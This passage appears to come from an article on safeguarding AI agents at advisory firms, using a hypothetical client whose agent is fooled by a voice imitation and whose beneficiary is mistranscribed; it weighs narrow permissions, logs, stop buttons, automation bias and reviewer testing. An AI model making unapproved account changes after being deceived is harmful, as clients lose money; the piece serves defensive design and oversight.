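- An employee follows the firm's policy and calls the number in the CRM. An imitation of Ruth's voice confirms the request.

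The agent never had permission to move money. The firm uses Ruth's phone number to confirm her identity, so changing it without approval is risky, even though the change looks harmless. When a firm decides which changes an agent may make alone, it should also consider how it uses each piece of information.

Narrow permissions, like Schwab's read-only limit on Claude, are the best protection because they work even when the model is fooled. An agent that writes meeting summaries doesn't need permission to change phone numbers. An agent that reads incoming email could propose changes for another part of the system to check, for example by texting Ruth's old number before replacing it.

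Narrow permissions also make the software less useful, which is awkward for a company selling agents that finish the work. An agent with read-only access couldn't have changed Ruth's number, but it couldn't have opened her account either.

Henry-Moreland and Kitces suggest adding a check on something the client has or on a physical trait. The firm could give Ruth a security key, ask her to read out a code from an app on her phone, or have her scan her thumbprint. Phones have had thumbprint scanners for years, but most small RIAs don't have the software to use them for this.

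Logs and a stop button help after something has gone wrong. If the firm discovers that the transcription software confuses Erin with Aaron, a good log would let it find every form the error might have affected. Almazora reports that Tandems keeps a full log of AI-assisted conversations with clients. A stop button helps only if someone notices a problem in time, and nothing in Ruth's form gave anyone a reason to press it.

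### How well do people catch AI's mistakes?

Firms rely on human review for nearly every mistake that permissions can't prevent. Lisa Salvi of Schwab told Burton that firms should "always have that human in the loop". But that person may not be paying attention. Ruth's adviser was in the loop when the wrong name went through.

There seems to be no published study of how often advisers catch mistakes in forms that AI agents prepare. The best evidence comes from research in other fields on "automation bias", the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the rate fell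 from 80% to 20%.

Checking a form should be easier than reading a mammogram, because anyone who remembers the meeting would see that "Aaron" is wrong. But the radiologists knew they were in an experiment and had a difficult image to concentrate on. An adviser with a queue of routine forms may well pay less attention. We can't use the results to estimate what share of errors advisers would miss, but they are a good reason not to assume it is small.

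Advisers may check an agent's work less carefully as the software improves, which could cancel out the benefit to clients. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one form out of 20 and the adviser catches 90% of the mistakes, so one form in 200 goes out wrong. If the agent improves to one mistake in 100 forms, but the adviser trusts it more and catches only half the mistakes, one form in 200 still goes out wrong.

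DeepVest's guidance, as Randall describes it, tells firms to concentrate their checks on client proposals and portfolio recommendations. It ranks meeting transcription as the lowest-risk use of AI and recommends only moderate supervision. That is sensible if the transcript stays in a file, but Ruth's problem began with a single word in a transcript. Once an agent can copy a transcript into a form, the transcript needs to be checked as carefully as the form.

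Firms can test whether their reviewers catch errors. Airport security software does this by sometimes showing screeners an image of a weapon that isn't in the bag. An RIA could add a few deliberately wrong forms to its approval queue, with a safeguard to stop them from going any further, and count how many its staff catch. The share caught would give the firm a measure of how well its review works, which it could also show an examiner.

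A firm can also make it harder for advisers to approve forms without thinking. It could ask the adviser to type the beneficiary's name before showing the agent's answer, and hold the form if the two differ. This takes a few seconds and only makes sense for the few answers that could cost a client a lot of money. Without a check like this, the approval log may hurt the firm. If it shows that the adviser approved Ruth's form four seconds after opening it, Erin's lawyer could use it to argue that the adviser didn't review the form properly.

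Ruth is the person most likely to catch the mistake. Her signature alone doesn't show that she checked the name, because it comes at the end of a long application. But before she signs, the firm could send her a short message: "You have chosen your nephew Aaron to inherit this account. Is that right?"
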